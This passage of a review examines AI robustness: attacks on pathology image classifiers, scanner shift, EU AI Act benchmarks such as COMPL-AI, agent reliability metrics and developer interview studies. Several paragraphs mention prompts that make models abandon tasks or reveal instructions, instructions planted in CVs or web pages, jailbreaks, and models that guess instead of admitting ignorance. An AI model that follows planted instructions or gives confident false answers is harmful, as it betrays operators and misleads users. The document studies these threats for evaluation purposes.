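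The team also tried *dual batch normalisation*, which uses separate internal statistics for normal and attacked images. It scored 0.946 on normal images and protected the CNN no better than ordinary adversarial training.

They preferred to replace the CNN with a *vision transformer*, which divides an image into patches and learns how they all relate. Without any special training, it matched the CNN on unaltered kidney images and scored 0.944, 0.908 and 0.827 under the three attacks. The team found that it kept the subtypes further apart in its internal representation, which may make it harder for a small change to an image to switch the predicted subtype.

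However, the adversarially trained CNN did better at all three strengths than the transformer without adversarial training, scoring 0.951, 0.944 and 0.932. The case for the transformer is stronger when developers can't predict the attack. Adversarial training also protected the CNN against four related attacks, but not against one that removes fine detail instead of adding noise. That attack succeeded on 69% to 76% of tiles with the adversarially trained CNN, compared with 45% to 62% with the transformer. Neither model was safe. Later work, including *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, describes successful attacks on vision transformers too.

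### Scanners and hospitals in 2026

Many newer pathology systems use a *foundation model*, a large network that is trained on many slides and that developers then adapt to particular tasks. Most of these models are vision transformers, so their performance shows whether the architecture that resisted attacks in 2022 also works with new equipment.

Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, tested 13 pathology models and one general image model. They scanned 384 breast cancer slides from a Stockholm hospital on five scanners, so only the scanner differed between versions of a slide. The classifiers they built on these models predicted properties such as tumour grade. AUROC mostly stayed similar across scanners, but the predicted probabilities shifted. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect,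 agreement between decisions for the same patient on different scanners ranged from about 0.4 to 0.85, depending on the model and task. Larger and newer models were not consistently better.

AUROC can hide this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores. If a scanner lowers every patient's score by 0.1, the order and the AUROC stay the same. But with a threshold of 0.5, everyone who would have scored between 0.5 and 0.6 now gets a negative result.

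Gao, Kwon and Ramirez (2026), in *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, found such an error in small networks they had trained to identify dividing cells by imitating foundation models. On images from one unfamiliar scanner, a network classified 21% of the cells as dividing when 35% were. They corrected the scores by adding a single number, chosen to align them with the larger model's predictions on unlabelled images from the new scanner. This raised the average F-score across three scanners from 0.725 to 0.762, as high as with a threshold chosen using the correct labels. Five images were nearly enough, but the method requires the larger model to be reliable on the new scanner.

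Differences between hospitals cause similar problems. In *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) examined 20 foundation models with data from 34 medical centres and found robustness deficits in all of them. Their robustness index measures how much a model groups images by biology rather than by the hospital they came from. Scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025). Further training raised the index of every model tested in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), with scores tending towards 0.9. But a higher index doesn't show that decisions at a particular threshold are stable, so a hospital would still have to check those.

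Some systems already give fairly stable results across scanners or on outside data. The model in *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images* outlines tumours, and its average overlap with the correct outline stayed between 82.9% and 84.6% on five scanners. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review, includes a prostate MRI tool approved for sale in the EU. On outside data, the tool's AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.91, but it still found 95% of significant cancers, down from 96%, and correctly cleared 67% of other patients, down from 68%. Its ranking got worse while its decisions barely changed, the reverse of what Thiringer and colleagues found with scanners.

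## Language models and agents: robustness as a set of benchmarks

A team that builds a tumour classifier can specify the classifier's purpose, the images it will receive and what counts as a right answer. This is much harder for a large language model, which generates text in response to a written prompt. One company may use a model to answer complaints while another uses it to rank job applicants, and the model's developer may not know about either use.

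Freiesleben and Grote's four-part claim is therefore hard to specify for a language model. The domain has no obvious boundary, because people can type anything. The target is unclear, since two replies to a customer can be worded differently and both be right. The tolerance depends on a use that the developer hasn't seen.

Most language models also choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose a customer-service assistant gets a certain question right 80% of the time. A tester asks it once with correct spelling and once with a typing error. Even if the error has no effect whatsoever, one answer will be right and the other wrong in

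0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%

of such pairs. The tester has to repeat both versions many times before blaming the spelling. Some models have a setting called temperature, and turning it down to zero removes the deliberate randomness. But Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, found that results at this setting still varied between runs, for reasons such as rounding in the computer's arithmetic and changes in server load.

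Developers mostly deal with these difficulties by using *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark replaces the undefined domain with a list of questions. This makes models comparable but leaves open how well the results apply to a particular product.

### COMPL-AI: from a principle to a number

The most explicit attempt to connect such benchmarks to the AI Act is *COMPL-AI Framework*, a 2024 paper from ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI. COMPL-AI runs tests on a model, whereas most online compliance checkers are only questionnaires about a system. The framework derives technical requirements from the ethical principles in Recital 27 and attaches benchmarks to each requirement where suitable ones exist. Three of the requirements fall under "technical robustness and safety".

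| Requirement | Test | What a good model does |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness and predictability | General-knowledge questions with spelling errors, dialect or new wording | Still answers correctly |
| | Passages and film reviews with a small edit that changes the right answer | Changes its answer |
| | Checks on whether related answers fit together | Avoids contradicting itself |
| Cyberattack resilience | Hand-written prompts that try to make the model drop its task, reveal its instructions or break set rules | Keeps to its instructions |
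| Corrigibility | None | – |

The edited passages are a valuable addition, because they expose a model that stays stable only by ignoring the details of a text.

Every benchmark gives a score between 0 and 1. COMPL-AI averages the benchmark scores to get a score for each requirement, then averages the requirement scores to get one for the principle. The paper reports results for 12 models, and newer models have since overtaken all of them. The results for five of the 12 show how the averaging works.

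| Model | Robustness and predictability | Cyberattack resilience | Technical robustness and safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3-70B | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3-8B | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.40 |

The paper concludes that smaller models tend to be less robust, especially older ones. It gives all requirements equal weight because the Act doesn't rank them. As a result, Qwen1.5-72B ranks slightly below Llama 3-8B overall, although it did better on robustness and predictability. The overall score in the last column doesn't show which model suits a particular use. A recruitment company whose main problem is badly formatted CVs might prefer Qwen, while one that worries about applicants hiding instructions in their CVs might prefer Llama.

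Corrigibility, roughly how easily people can correct a system or its results, has no benchmark because it lacks a clear technical definition and depends on the rest of the system. COMPL-AI takes the requirement from Article 7, which lists what the Commission considers when deciding which uses count as high-risk, including whether people can easily correct or reverse an outcome. That seems to depend mostly on the setting. For example, whether an employer can reconsider a rejected applicant doesn't depend on the language model, so a test of the model alone was unlikely to measure corrigibility. The score doesn't reflect the omission because it is the average of the two requirements that do have tests.

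INSAIT and LatticeFlow later applied the framework to smaller models derived from those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, and reported significant compliance gaps. According to the project page, *COMPL-AI* (ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI), a second version is in progress, with new benchmarks that should remain difficult for the leading models. The robustness tests look similar to those in the first version, but the general-knowledge questions now come from a harder set, and there is still no test for corrigibility.

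### What a benchmark score leaves out

COMPL-AI tests a model in isolation. The paper quotes the Act's sentence on backups and other redundancy, but no benchmark checks whether a backup exists or works. The paper also finds that the principle of human oversight imposes no technical requirement on the model. This is reasonable, because the handover from a chatbot to a member of staff is part of the product. But a model that scores 0.83 could be used in a product with no fallback plan, while one that scores 0.40 could draft replies that a person always reads before sending.

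The score is also a poor guide to performance in the deployer's setting. Results on misspelled exam questions, for example, are weak evidence of how a model will handle two-column Spanish CVs or customers who paste half an email into a chat window. The team still has to collect such inputs and choose a threshold for acceptable performance on them.

A robustness score can mislead readers when it comes from a simpler check than the intended test. *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard that staff at BNP Paribas use to review language models against COMPL-AI's requirements. Of the 18 requirements, 12 have benchmarks. In a trial, four small open models all scored a perfect 1.000 for robustness. The bank's installation did not provide the word probabilities that the proper test needs, so the dashboard had run a simpler check instead.

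That number then went into an overall rating, which weights resilience to attack at 35%, toxic output at 25%, and privacy and robustness at 20% each. For Llama 3.1 8B, the calculation is

0.35 × 0.375 + 0.25 × 0.750 + 0.20 × 0.728 + 0.20 × 1.000 ≈ 0.664

or 66.4 out of 100. Without robustness, and with the other weights scaled up to compensate, the rating would be about 58. The privacy score was also the same for all four models, because that test scans a set of artificial documents and doesn't involve the model. So 40% of the rating could not distinguish one model from another.

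Quériaux and colleagues acknowledge this, and the dashboard marks the robustness row as a substitute check, but the overall gauge has no such mark. The gauge changes colour at 40 and 70, thresholds that the team describes as policy choices rather than properties of the Act.

They also tested whether the dashboard helped people read results. Ten people each answered six questions in both formats, and together they got 27 right with the raw files and 42 with the dashboard. But the dashboard did worse when they were asked how many benchmarks had been run, which a reviewer needs to know to see how many tests support a score. Only three people got this right from the dashboard, compared with seven from the raw files. The study is weak evidence about compliance staff, because nine of the ten were AI researchers and everyone used the raw files first.

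Benchmarks also become less useful over time. One cause is *saturation*, when most models get nearly everything right and the test no longer separates them. Another is *contamination*, when test questions end up in the training data and a model can repeat memorised answers. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that found signs of contamination in many leading models for two mathematics benchmarks.

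Replacing a benchmark's old questions can make new scores hard to compare with earlier ones. The COMPL-AI project warns that scores from its two versions are not directly comparable, even on a benchmark with the same name, because the evaluation method has changed. If a provider reports 0.83 on the first version and 0.75 on the second, nobody can tell from those scores whether its system has become less robust. This is a problem under a law that requires consistent performance throughout a system's life. A provider could reduce it by running both versions once on the same model to see how much of the difference comes from the test.

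More questions wouldn't necessarily help. Prandi and colleagues used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which is separate from Article 15. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions concerned a tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. A large set of exam questions, each asked once, cannot show whether a model would get the same question right again, even if reliability seems well covered by the number of questions. Prandi and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks alone are not sufficient evidence of compliance, which seems right for robustness as well.

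### Measuring an agent's reliability apart from its success

Repeated runs matter more for agents, which take actions such as looking up a booking and issuing a refund, than for models that only answer questions. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University argue that the usual measure, the average share of tasks an agent completes, leaves out most of what an operator needs to know. An agent that always fails at the same kind of refund is easier to work around than one that fails at random, even if their averages are equal.

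They propose twelve metrics in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. To measure consistency of outcomes, they run each task five times and calculate

consistency = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. An agent that succeeds all five times scores 1, but with four successes it scores only 0.36 and with three 0.04. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, because an operator at least knows what will happen. Other metrics in the group measure whether the agent takes similar steps and uses similar resources in each run.

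For robustness, they divide the success rate under changed conditions by the normal rate, and cap the result at 1. The changes are of three kinds:

- faults, such as a tool that fails to respond, which they introduce with a probability of 20%;
- altered surroundings, such as a database that returns the same fields in another order or uses a different date format;
- rewordings of the instructions that keep the meaning.

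A ratio penalizes weak systems more than the subtraction used for the road-sign readers does. An agent that falls from 60% to 54% scores 0.9, while one that falls from 20% to 14% scores 0.7, although both lost six percentage points. This partly corrects for weak systems having fewer points to lose.

Predictability concerns the agent's confidence, which the researchers obtain by asking it to rate its own work after each task. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which results to check, because it is the same for failures and successes. The researchers therefore also measure *discrimination*, which is how well confidence separates successes from failures.

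The overall reliability score excludes safety. An agent that behaves well 99 times and then does something catastrophic would still have an excellent average, so safety is instead a limit that other strengths can't offset.

The team tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. One simulates an airline's customer service, and the other, GAIA, contains general tasks that require web browsing and work with files. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. The results for individual metrics are more useful:

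- Most models coped well with faults and altered surroundings, but many still did worse when someone reworded the instructions. The newest generally improved a little on this.
- Calibration improved noticeably. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse.
- Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to solve a task.
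- Recent models broke fewer safety rules. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation.

The main finding, that reliability lags behind accuracy, needs some care because the two scales differ. In one set of results on the study's website, Princeton University's *Safety on GAIA*, an agent that completed 20.0% of tasks had an overall reliability of 0.76, and one that completed 74.7% had 0.80. An agent that fails nearly every task can still get a high reliability score by failing consistently and reporting low confidence, which left the better agent little room to score higher. The separate metrics avoid some of this problem, and an operator would learn more from them than from the average.

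Earlier researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the airline benchmark's 50 tasks, so the team used only the other 26. Predictability improved for almost every agent once the faulty tasks were removed. An agent that solves a task and says it is confident will look overconfident if it is then marked wrong. Each of the remaining tasks makes up almost 4% of the test, so small differences between agents mean little.

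Rabanser and colleagues deliberately left out attacks. An agent that reads web pages, emails or uploaded documents may encounter instructions planted by an outsider and follow them instead of its operator's. Good results on reworded prompts don't show that an agent can resist this. COMPL-AI's attack prompts cover part of the problem, but a fixed list probably understates what an attacker can do by adjusting the attack until it works.

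The researchers suggest that an agent should meet minimum levels of consistency and safety before it moves from a trial to real use, with stricter levels for agents that work alone. In their example, an agent that completes 90% of tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable if nobody does. They give no general minimum, so the operator again has to choose one.

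### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

A language model can fail safely on a question it can't answer by admitting that it doesn't know. Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, test this in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one, according to Artificial Analysis (2025).

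On the page for the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the firm defines the "hallucination rate" as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals)

It measures how often a model guesses when it fails to give a correct answer. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, have the lowest rate, 4%.

The model that gets the most questions right guesses far more often when it lacks the answer. Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum setting, answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It therefore answers about 12% of the questions incorrectly, or roughly 57% of the 21% it doesn't get right.

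A low rate isn't enough to make a model reliable either. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates at 8%. If a hypothetical small model answered 10% of questions correctly, answered 8% of the rest incorrectly and declined the others, it would give about 7 wrong answers for every 10 correct ones. Claude Fable 5.2 gives 12 for every 79, or about 1.5 for every 10. A user has much better reason to trust an answer from Claude Fable 5.2, even though it is less likely to decline when it lacks the correct answer.

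Which of these matters depends on the product. If hospital staff look up every question the model declines to answer, a wrong guess is much worse than a refusal. In a quiz game, the reverse may be true.

Version 1.1 of the benchmark behind these figures dropped questions that had become too easy, so most models now score lower even though they have not got worse. There is little sign of contamination, since average scores across 86 models differed by only 0.2 points between the published questions and those the firm keeps private.

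### Building on someone else's model

Many companies sell AI products built on models they did not make. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* examines what this means for a company that must comply with the AI Act. Researchers and staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo imagined a recruitment system that uses another firm's language model, without further training, to extract information from CVs, score applicants and produce a shortlist. They turned Articles 9 to 15 and an annex on documentation into 94 checklist items and 488 questions.

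The developer of the recruitment system is legally responsible for the answers but doesn't have all the evidence. The table below sorts some of the issues by who has the evidence.

| Issue | What the developer can find out | What depends on the model's maker |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual CV layouts and hidden text | Whether they change the ranking, by testing altered CVs | What defences the model already has |
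| The influence of one detail in a CV | How the score changes when the detail is removed | Why the model responds that way |
| Service failures | Whether the backup works | How often and why the service fails |
| Changes to the model | Whether outputs have shifted | What changed, and whether to give notice |
| Training | Whatever the maker's documents include | The data, the methods and the reasons for design choices |

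The first two rows are encouraging because most tests of robustness in the narrow sense need only inputs and outputs, so a developer can run them on a model it knows almost nothing about. For example, it can change the layout of two hundred CVs and count how many applicants move on or off the shortlist. But it can't explain the result, or judge from the training data where else the system is likely to fail. If the training data included few Portuguese CVs, only the model's maker can know this in advance, so the developer has to discover it by testing.

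The Act gives limited help to developers who build on another company's model. The model's maker must give them documentation, but only the EU's AI Office and national authorities can obtain the fuller version, which explains the training process and the main design choices. Trade secrets can further restrict what developers receive. The EU's code of practice includes a form for documenting models, but signing the code is voluntary and the form adds little for these developers.

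Models with openly available weights make some of this easier. A developer can keep a fixed copy and examine its internal calculations, although open weights don't reveal the training data. For open models, the study also lists reports of tests that detect whether a model has got worse after a change. Limiting these tests to open models seems too narrow, since a developer can also send the same two hundred CVs to a closed model every week and compare the rankings. The disadvantage of a closed model is that a developer who finds a problem can't go back to the old version if the maker has withdrawn it.

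Such a change may also have legal consequences. The toolkit gives a switch to a new version of the underlying model's architecture as an example of a possible substantial modification, which could require a new conformity assessment. An upgrade the maker considers routine could therefore mean months of work for the recruitment company.

The study has not yet tested its toolkit with users, so it is unclear how many of the 488 questions a working team could answer. As a partial remedy, it points to the Act's requirement that makers and developers agree in writing on the information and technical access the developer needs. The AI Office is supposed to recommend template terms for these agreements but had not published any when the study appeared. For robustness, a useful contract would require notice before the model changes and a period in which both versions are available, so that the developer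 can run its tests on each.

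## How developers understand and practise robustness

Every text discussed so far leaves some work to the team building the system, such as choosing a threshold or negotiating with the maker of a language model. Researchers have interviewed and surveyed such teams since at least 2021, but mostly about trustworthy or safe AI as a whole. Robustness is usually one item among several in their results, sometimes under another name, so it takes some care to judge what the answers show.

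### Who asked about robustness, and in what words

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked about robustness most directly, in *Industry Practitioners' Perspectives on AI Model Quality*. They interviewed 15 people at 15 companies in five countries, whose work ranged from detecting fraud to recommending products. Each rated nine qualities of a model from 1 (not important) to 5 (critically important). Twelve rated robustness 4 or 5, compared with all 15 for correctness and 11 for efficiency. Ten rated fairness 1 or 2.

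The interviewers used slides to define each quality, so the ratings apply to the researchers' broad definition of robustness. It covers reliable and benign results on new or noisy data, resistance to adversarial changes, and safety. The team considered treating security separately but decided against it, because practitioners saw both security and robustness as a matter of how a model copes with attacks and anomalies. Someone who gave robustness a 5 could therefore have been thinking of deliberate attacks or of noisy data.

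The researchers then put their conclusions to 50 practitioners from an online panel. One statement was that regulation pushes companies towards robustness, explainability, fairness or privacy, depending on the field. It scored 4.24 out of 5 for agreement, but a respondent could have agreed with it because of privacy law alone. The importance ratings for robustness come only from the 15 interviews.

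In *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied developers who build products on models that others have trained. They interviewed 18 of these developers about AI safety without defining the term, and eight brought up the model's reliability or robustness. These developers were concerned about performance in critical fields such as healthcare and on varied inputs, and about hallucination in language models. In a follow-up survey, 86 practitioners rated the importance of eight concerns. Reliability and robustness ranked sixth, at 4.27 out of 5, though all eight concerns scored between 4.21 and 4.56.

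The same team sorted 874 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms. Failures of reliability or robustness were the most common kind, with 440 cases (50.3%). This comparison can't show that developers underrate the most common kind of failure, because the database mostly contains failures that the public can see, such as a driverless car running a red light, while a leak of training data may never become public. The category also doesn't separate systems that failed because conditions had changed from those that were simply inaccurate.

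McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK about data, compliance and the seven EU requirements. The interviews therefore covered robustness in the broad sense used in the guidelines. Nine participants worked in IT infrastructure, cybersecurity or data analytics, and the rest in jobs such as marketing and customer support. None was a machine-learning engineer. For robustness, the researchers relied mainly on the nine technical participants, whose work is closer to running AI systems than to building models. Of all 15, eight raised problems with reliability or accuracy, and three mentioned data poisoning or adversarial attacks.

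*AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues, 2021), the oldest of these studies, reports interviews with 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The interviews used the Australian government's eight ethics principles. One of these, "reliability and safety", requires a system to operate reliably for its intended purpose throughout its life. It came up in 19 interviews, more than any other principle. All the interviewees worked for one research organisation, so their customers and deadlines may differ from those of a company selling software.

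*Trustworthy AI in practice* (Baldassarre, Gigante and colleagues, 2024) has the least obvious connection to robustness. The study collected 23 survey answers and held 11 interviews with the same questions. It started from the five principles that Jobin and colleagues had found in more than half of ethics guidelines, dropped responsibility, and matched the other four to definitions from the EU guidelines. It labelled these four transparency, fairness, security and privacy. By elimination, "security" stands for non-maleficence, and the closest EU requirement is technical robustness and safety, so robustness most likely ended up under security. Seventeen of the 34 respondents had encountered security in their projects, but the results don't show how many of them meant a fall in performance under changed conditions.

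Two of the researchers independently coded 23 quotations from the interviews, and their agreement was low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.259 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The kappa for the interviews by Wang and colleagues was 0.76. The coders settled their differences by discussion, but another pair might have found other themes. The counts from the multiple-choice questions don't have this problem, so they deserve more weight.

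| Study | Sample | Term in the questions | How robustness comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 15 interviews, 50 survey answers | Robustness | Directly, with security and safety included |
| Gao and colleagues | 18 interviews, 86 survey answers | AI safety | Interviewees raised it; the survey then paired it with reliability |
| McCormack and colleagues | 15 interviews | The seven EU requirements | As one requirement |
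| Sanderson and colleagues | 21 interviews | Reliability and safety | Inside that principle |
| Baldassarre and colleagues | 11 interviews, 23 survey answers | Security | Probably inside that label |

### Five readings of the value

Developers told that a system must be robust could take this to mean that it is accurate on test data, is secure, has good data or fails safely. They could also conclude that robustness is somebody else's job. The studies provide much stronger evidence for some of these readings than for others.

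#### Accuracy on held-out data

A good score on *held-out data*, the examples that developers set aside from the training data for testing, demonstrates generalisation but not necessarily robustness. The interviews contain little sign that developers confuse the two. One CSIRO interviewee warned that pushing for accuracy can make a model more complex and so more easily upset by perturbations. The practitioners in Wang and colleagues' study rated correctness and robustness separately, although the distinction was already in the study's slides.

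Language models make robustness harder to distinguish from accuracy. Gao and colleagues' interviewees associated hallucination with reliability and robustness, but a model that invents an answer to an ordinary, correctly spelled question has made an accuracy error, since the conditions have not changed. When time is short, developers may also favour accuracy simply because they value it more, as the ten in the AI-PROGNOSIS survey did when they ranked it first. A team can prioritise accuracy and still understand what robustness is.

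#### Security

Developers often treat robustness and security as the same thing. One interviewee who works on financial fraud told Wang and colleagues that, to comply with the law, a generative model must withstand "jailbreaking", meaning prompts designed to bypass its safeguards. The researchers link this to the EU AI Act, which they describe as forbidding harmful content such as instructions for making a bomb. Article 15 of the Act contains no such ban, and it covers manipulation under cybersecurity. A company that relied on this reading could collect evidence about jailbreaks but none about errors and faults.

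Researchers usually use the terms more strictly. *From Guidelines to Practice* (Singer, Brecker and Sunyaev, 2024) reviews 39 articles on techniques for trustworthy AI and lists robustness, security and performance as separate qualities. It associates robustness with unknown scenarios and anomalies, and security with intentional attacks.

Even developers who associate robustness with attacks may not test for them. Of the strategies Baldassarre and colleagues listed for preventing problems, respondents used injecting malicious data points the least. Generating adversarial samples was the least used strategy for discovering problems. These answers concern all four principles and come from a small sample, but they don't suggest that attack testing is routine. Three of McCormack and colleagues' interviewees, two of them in non-technical jobs, considered their existing security measures sufficient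 for at least part of their AI.

#### Data quality

Developers most often respond to robustness problems by working on the data. In Baldassarre and colleagues' survey, the two most common repairs were improving the dataset and adding artificial examples to it. Ensuring dataset quality was also the most frequent practice in Gao and colleagues' survey, at 3.25 on a scale from 1 to 4. One of McCormack and colleagues' interviewees had introduced dashboards that check data for completeness, validity and consistency, and reported that the company's models improved.

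Perhaps the best example of robustness work in these studies comes from the developer of a speech recogniser for children in several rural areas. The developer worked with local organisations to record a wider range of accents, then trained the model further on the recordings. In Freiesleben and Grote's four-part form, the modifier is the accent and the domain is the areas where the children live. Gao and colleagues discuss the case under dataset quality, so someone searching their results for "robustness" would probably miss it.

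Better data can make a model more robust, but developers still need to measure the improvement. Wang and colleagues found that several teams had given up on detecting data drift. One interviewee said that the metrics sometimes missed drift and sometimes detected drift that had no effect on the model. Another said that waiting for performance to fall meant retraining too late. These teams instead retrain at fixed intervals, such as weekly for a recommendation system, or after collecting a set amount of new data. For example, a team that looks for fake documents retrains after finding 50 good examples.

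Retraining a model on a fixed schedule is sensible and takes few resources, but the team may not know how far performance fell between updates. A retraining schedule alone is therefore poor evidence of the consistent performance that the AI Act requires from high-risk systems.

Rare events make robustness even harder to measure. In fraud detection, one interviewee's field, fewer than one case in a thousand may be fraudulent, so a test set of 20,000 transactions would contain at most about 20 frauds. Suppose a detector finds 16 of 20 frauds under normal conditions and 13 of 20 after a bank changes its payment form. That is a drop of 15 percentage points, but it represents only three cases and could easily be due to chance. The team looking for fake documents partly addresses the shortage through *active learning*, in which a person first labels the uploads for which the model's predictions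 are least certain. The interviewee reported an AUC up to 10% better than with randomly chosen examples.

#### Safe failure

Some of the CSIRO interviewees thought about robustness as what happens when something breaks. One considered failing safely to be of prime importance and something to plan while building the system, but admitted that nobody can foresee every way it might fail. The same person described having to decide whether a system that is missing a piece of information should carry on without it, assume the answer is yes, or assume it is no. In a hospital system that checks for allergies, this choice could determine whether a patient gets a dangerous drug.

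Another interviewee worked on drones, which by law needed a human pilot who could take over at any time. The pilot might flick the switch to take control and find that the drone doesn't respond. The drone has a fallback plan on paper, but the plan depends on the system that has just failed. A test of how well the drone follows a target would not reveal this problem.

Safe failure comes up much less outside CSIRO. McCormack and colleagues heard about backup buildings and the ability to return to an earlier state. Like AESIA's backups, these measures don't catch a wrong answer. Gao and colleagues list 15 safety practices from their interviews, and none is a fallback plan. The closest practice is filtering the model's inputs and outputs.

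#### Another team's job

Many developers act as though robustness were someone else's responsibility, though few would define it that way. Eight of the 18 developers interviewed by Gao and colleagues relied on model suppliers to follow safety practices, often because of the suppliers' reputation. One mentioned disclaimers as a way to avoid responsibility for safety breaches. At CSIRO, one interviewee said that whether a system still works in ten years is outside the developers' control, so they "shouldn't really care about it". A colleague disagreed, saying that the creator of a technology is as responsible as the people who decide how to use it.

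Developers can sometimes reasonably leave work to others. Four of Wang and colleagues' interviewees rated the ease of deploying and scaling a model at 1 or 2, because cloud platforms now handle both. A platform can add computers when demand rises, whatever the model is for. Robustness can't be left to a platform in the same way, because someone who knows the model's purpose has to decide, for example, which accents a speech recogniser should handle. A supplier can test a model under general conditions, but the team that knows the domain of use has to do the remaining tests.

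### Why known problems stay in place

Half of the people in Baldassarre and colleagues' study, 17 of 34, reported that their team had not fixed a trustworthiness problem after finding it. Twelve said their team had dealt with it directly, and five said a third party had. The researchers sought participants who already knew something about trustworthy AI, so the share reporting an unfixed problem might be higher among developers in general.

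Twelve people gave reasons for not fixing a problem. Seven said a fix would have taken too long, and six said it would probably have made the system perform worse. Nobody said the team had no idea what to do. The answers cover all four principles, so they don't show how many robustness problems went unfixed, but both reasons apply easily to robustness. Adversarial training, for instance, takes extra work, and it lowered the stomach cancer classifier's performance on normal images.

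#### What clients demand

Robustness may get little time because clients ask for other things. When a team at CSIRO first met stakeholders about a system that calculates risk scores, the stakeholders wanted to see what lay behind a score, but nobody asked how well the algorithm predicted. A developer in Gao and colleagues' study said that banks' customers put privacy first. For search, speed matters most, and one of Wang and colleagues' interviewees said that over 30% of users give up after waiting more than a second. Adding another model to check the first one's answers might make the search more robust, but the check would have to finish within that second.

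Clients can also undo careful work after delivery. A CSIRO team built a system to make recommendations using criteria it had agreed with a client, but the client then made decisions on other grounds. Another interviewee expected warnings about the limits of the data to get lost once the system was in use. A threshold that was reasonable for the agreed use may be far too lenient for the actual use.

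#### Tools for the late stages

Most of Baldassarre and colleagues' respondents worked on trustworthiness during design and development, and very few did so while gathering requirements or during deployment. To deal with problems, they most wanted a tool to monitor a model after release. In Gao and colleagues' survey, 85% agreed that the lack of monitoring systems was a challenge.

Some of these tools exist. Singer and colleagues found techniques for every phase of development, including monitoring a model's inputs and outputs once it is in use. They complain that the tools exist in isolation and each covers only one or a few qualities, so developers have to assemble a working set themselves. Inexperience may also be a factor. More than half of Baldassarre and colleagues' respondents said that at most 30% of their projects reached production, and developers who have rarely released a system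 have had little reason to look for ways to monitor one.

#### Rules in legal language

A developer at a large company told Gao and colleagues that a rule banned any "untrusted third-party library" but nobody had defined "untrusted", so the team sometimes had to decide for itself. Terms such as "appropriate level" and "as resilient as possible" in Article 15 of the AI Act cause the same difficulty, with higher stakes. Five of McCormack and colleagues' 15 interviewees were confused about how the Act would affect them, and participants felt the lack of the kind of guidance that exists for the GDPR.

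Developers far from the market may not see the law as their concern. Bruijne, Mols and Pridmore (2025), in *Transformations and Revelations*, followed an EU-funded project on trustworthy AI and interviewed 22 people, mostly project partners. One developer said that the team didn't have to be expert in regulation, while a project adviser worried that the Commission's approach had turned ethics into filling out forms. Yet the GDPR and the coming AI Act came up regularly in the project's documents, and the partners had drawn up 81 requirements. Interviews may therefore understate how much the law affects people's work.

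In *Actionable Trustworthy AI with a Knowledge-based Debugger*, Sandulu, Šipka and colleagues argue that technical staff struggle to turn legal requirements into specifications. As evidence, they cite a 2019 report in which 79% of technical workers wanted concrete resources on ethical questions, but that report predates even the proposal for the AI Act. They propose a tool that would match a team's data and model with known risks, including robustness risks, and suggest remedies for a person to approve. They report no results from using such a tool.

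#### Ownership

Ten of McCormack and colleagues' interviewees described departments that worked in isolation, and ten wanted clearer lines of responsibility. Some had seen each department expect another to handle compliance, which they regarded as paperwork that kept people from their real work. The AI Act makes the provider responsible, but a provider may employ thousands of people, and the EU assessment list has no field for the name of the person responsible for an answer.

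Incentives make unclear ownership of robustness thresholds worse. Interviewees said that bonuses often depended on getting a system certified, and that auditors sometimes discussed their findings with the company before writing the official report. If nobody has to defend a threshold and several people's pay depends on passing, the threshold will probably be easy to meet. This is a reason to have it approved by someone who gains nothing from the result.

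### What practitioners ask for

The requests are fairly consistent across the studies:

- tools that monitor a system in use and raise an alarm before users complain;
- benchmarks that suit the actual task, and fuller documentation of the models that developers build on;
- practical guidance for each stage of development, including a reference book that matches problems with solutions;
- certificates based on measurements, with assessments that continue after the first audit;
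- more specialists, and perhaps a legally required AI officer like the data protection officer under the GDPR.

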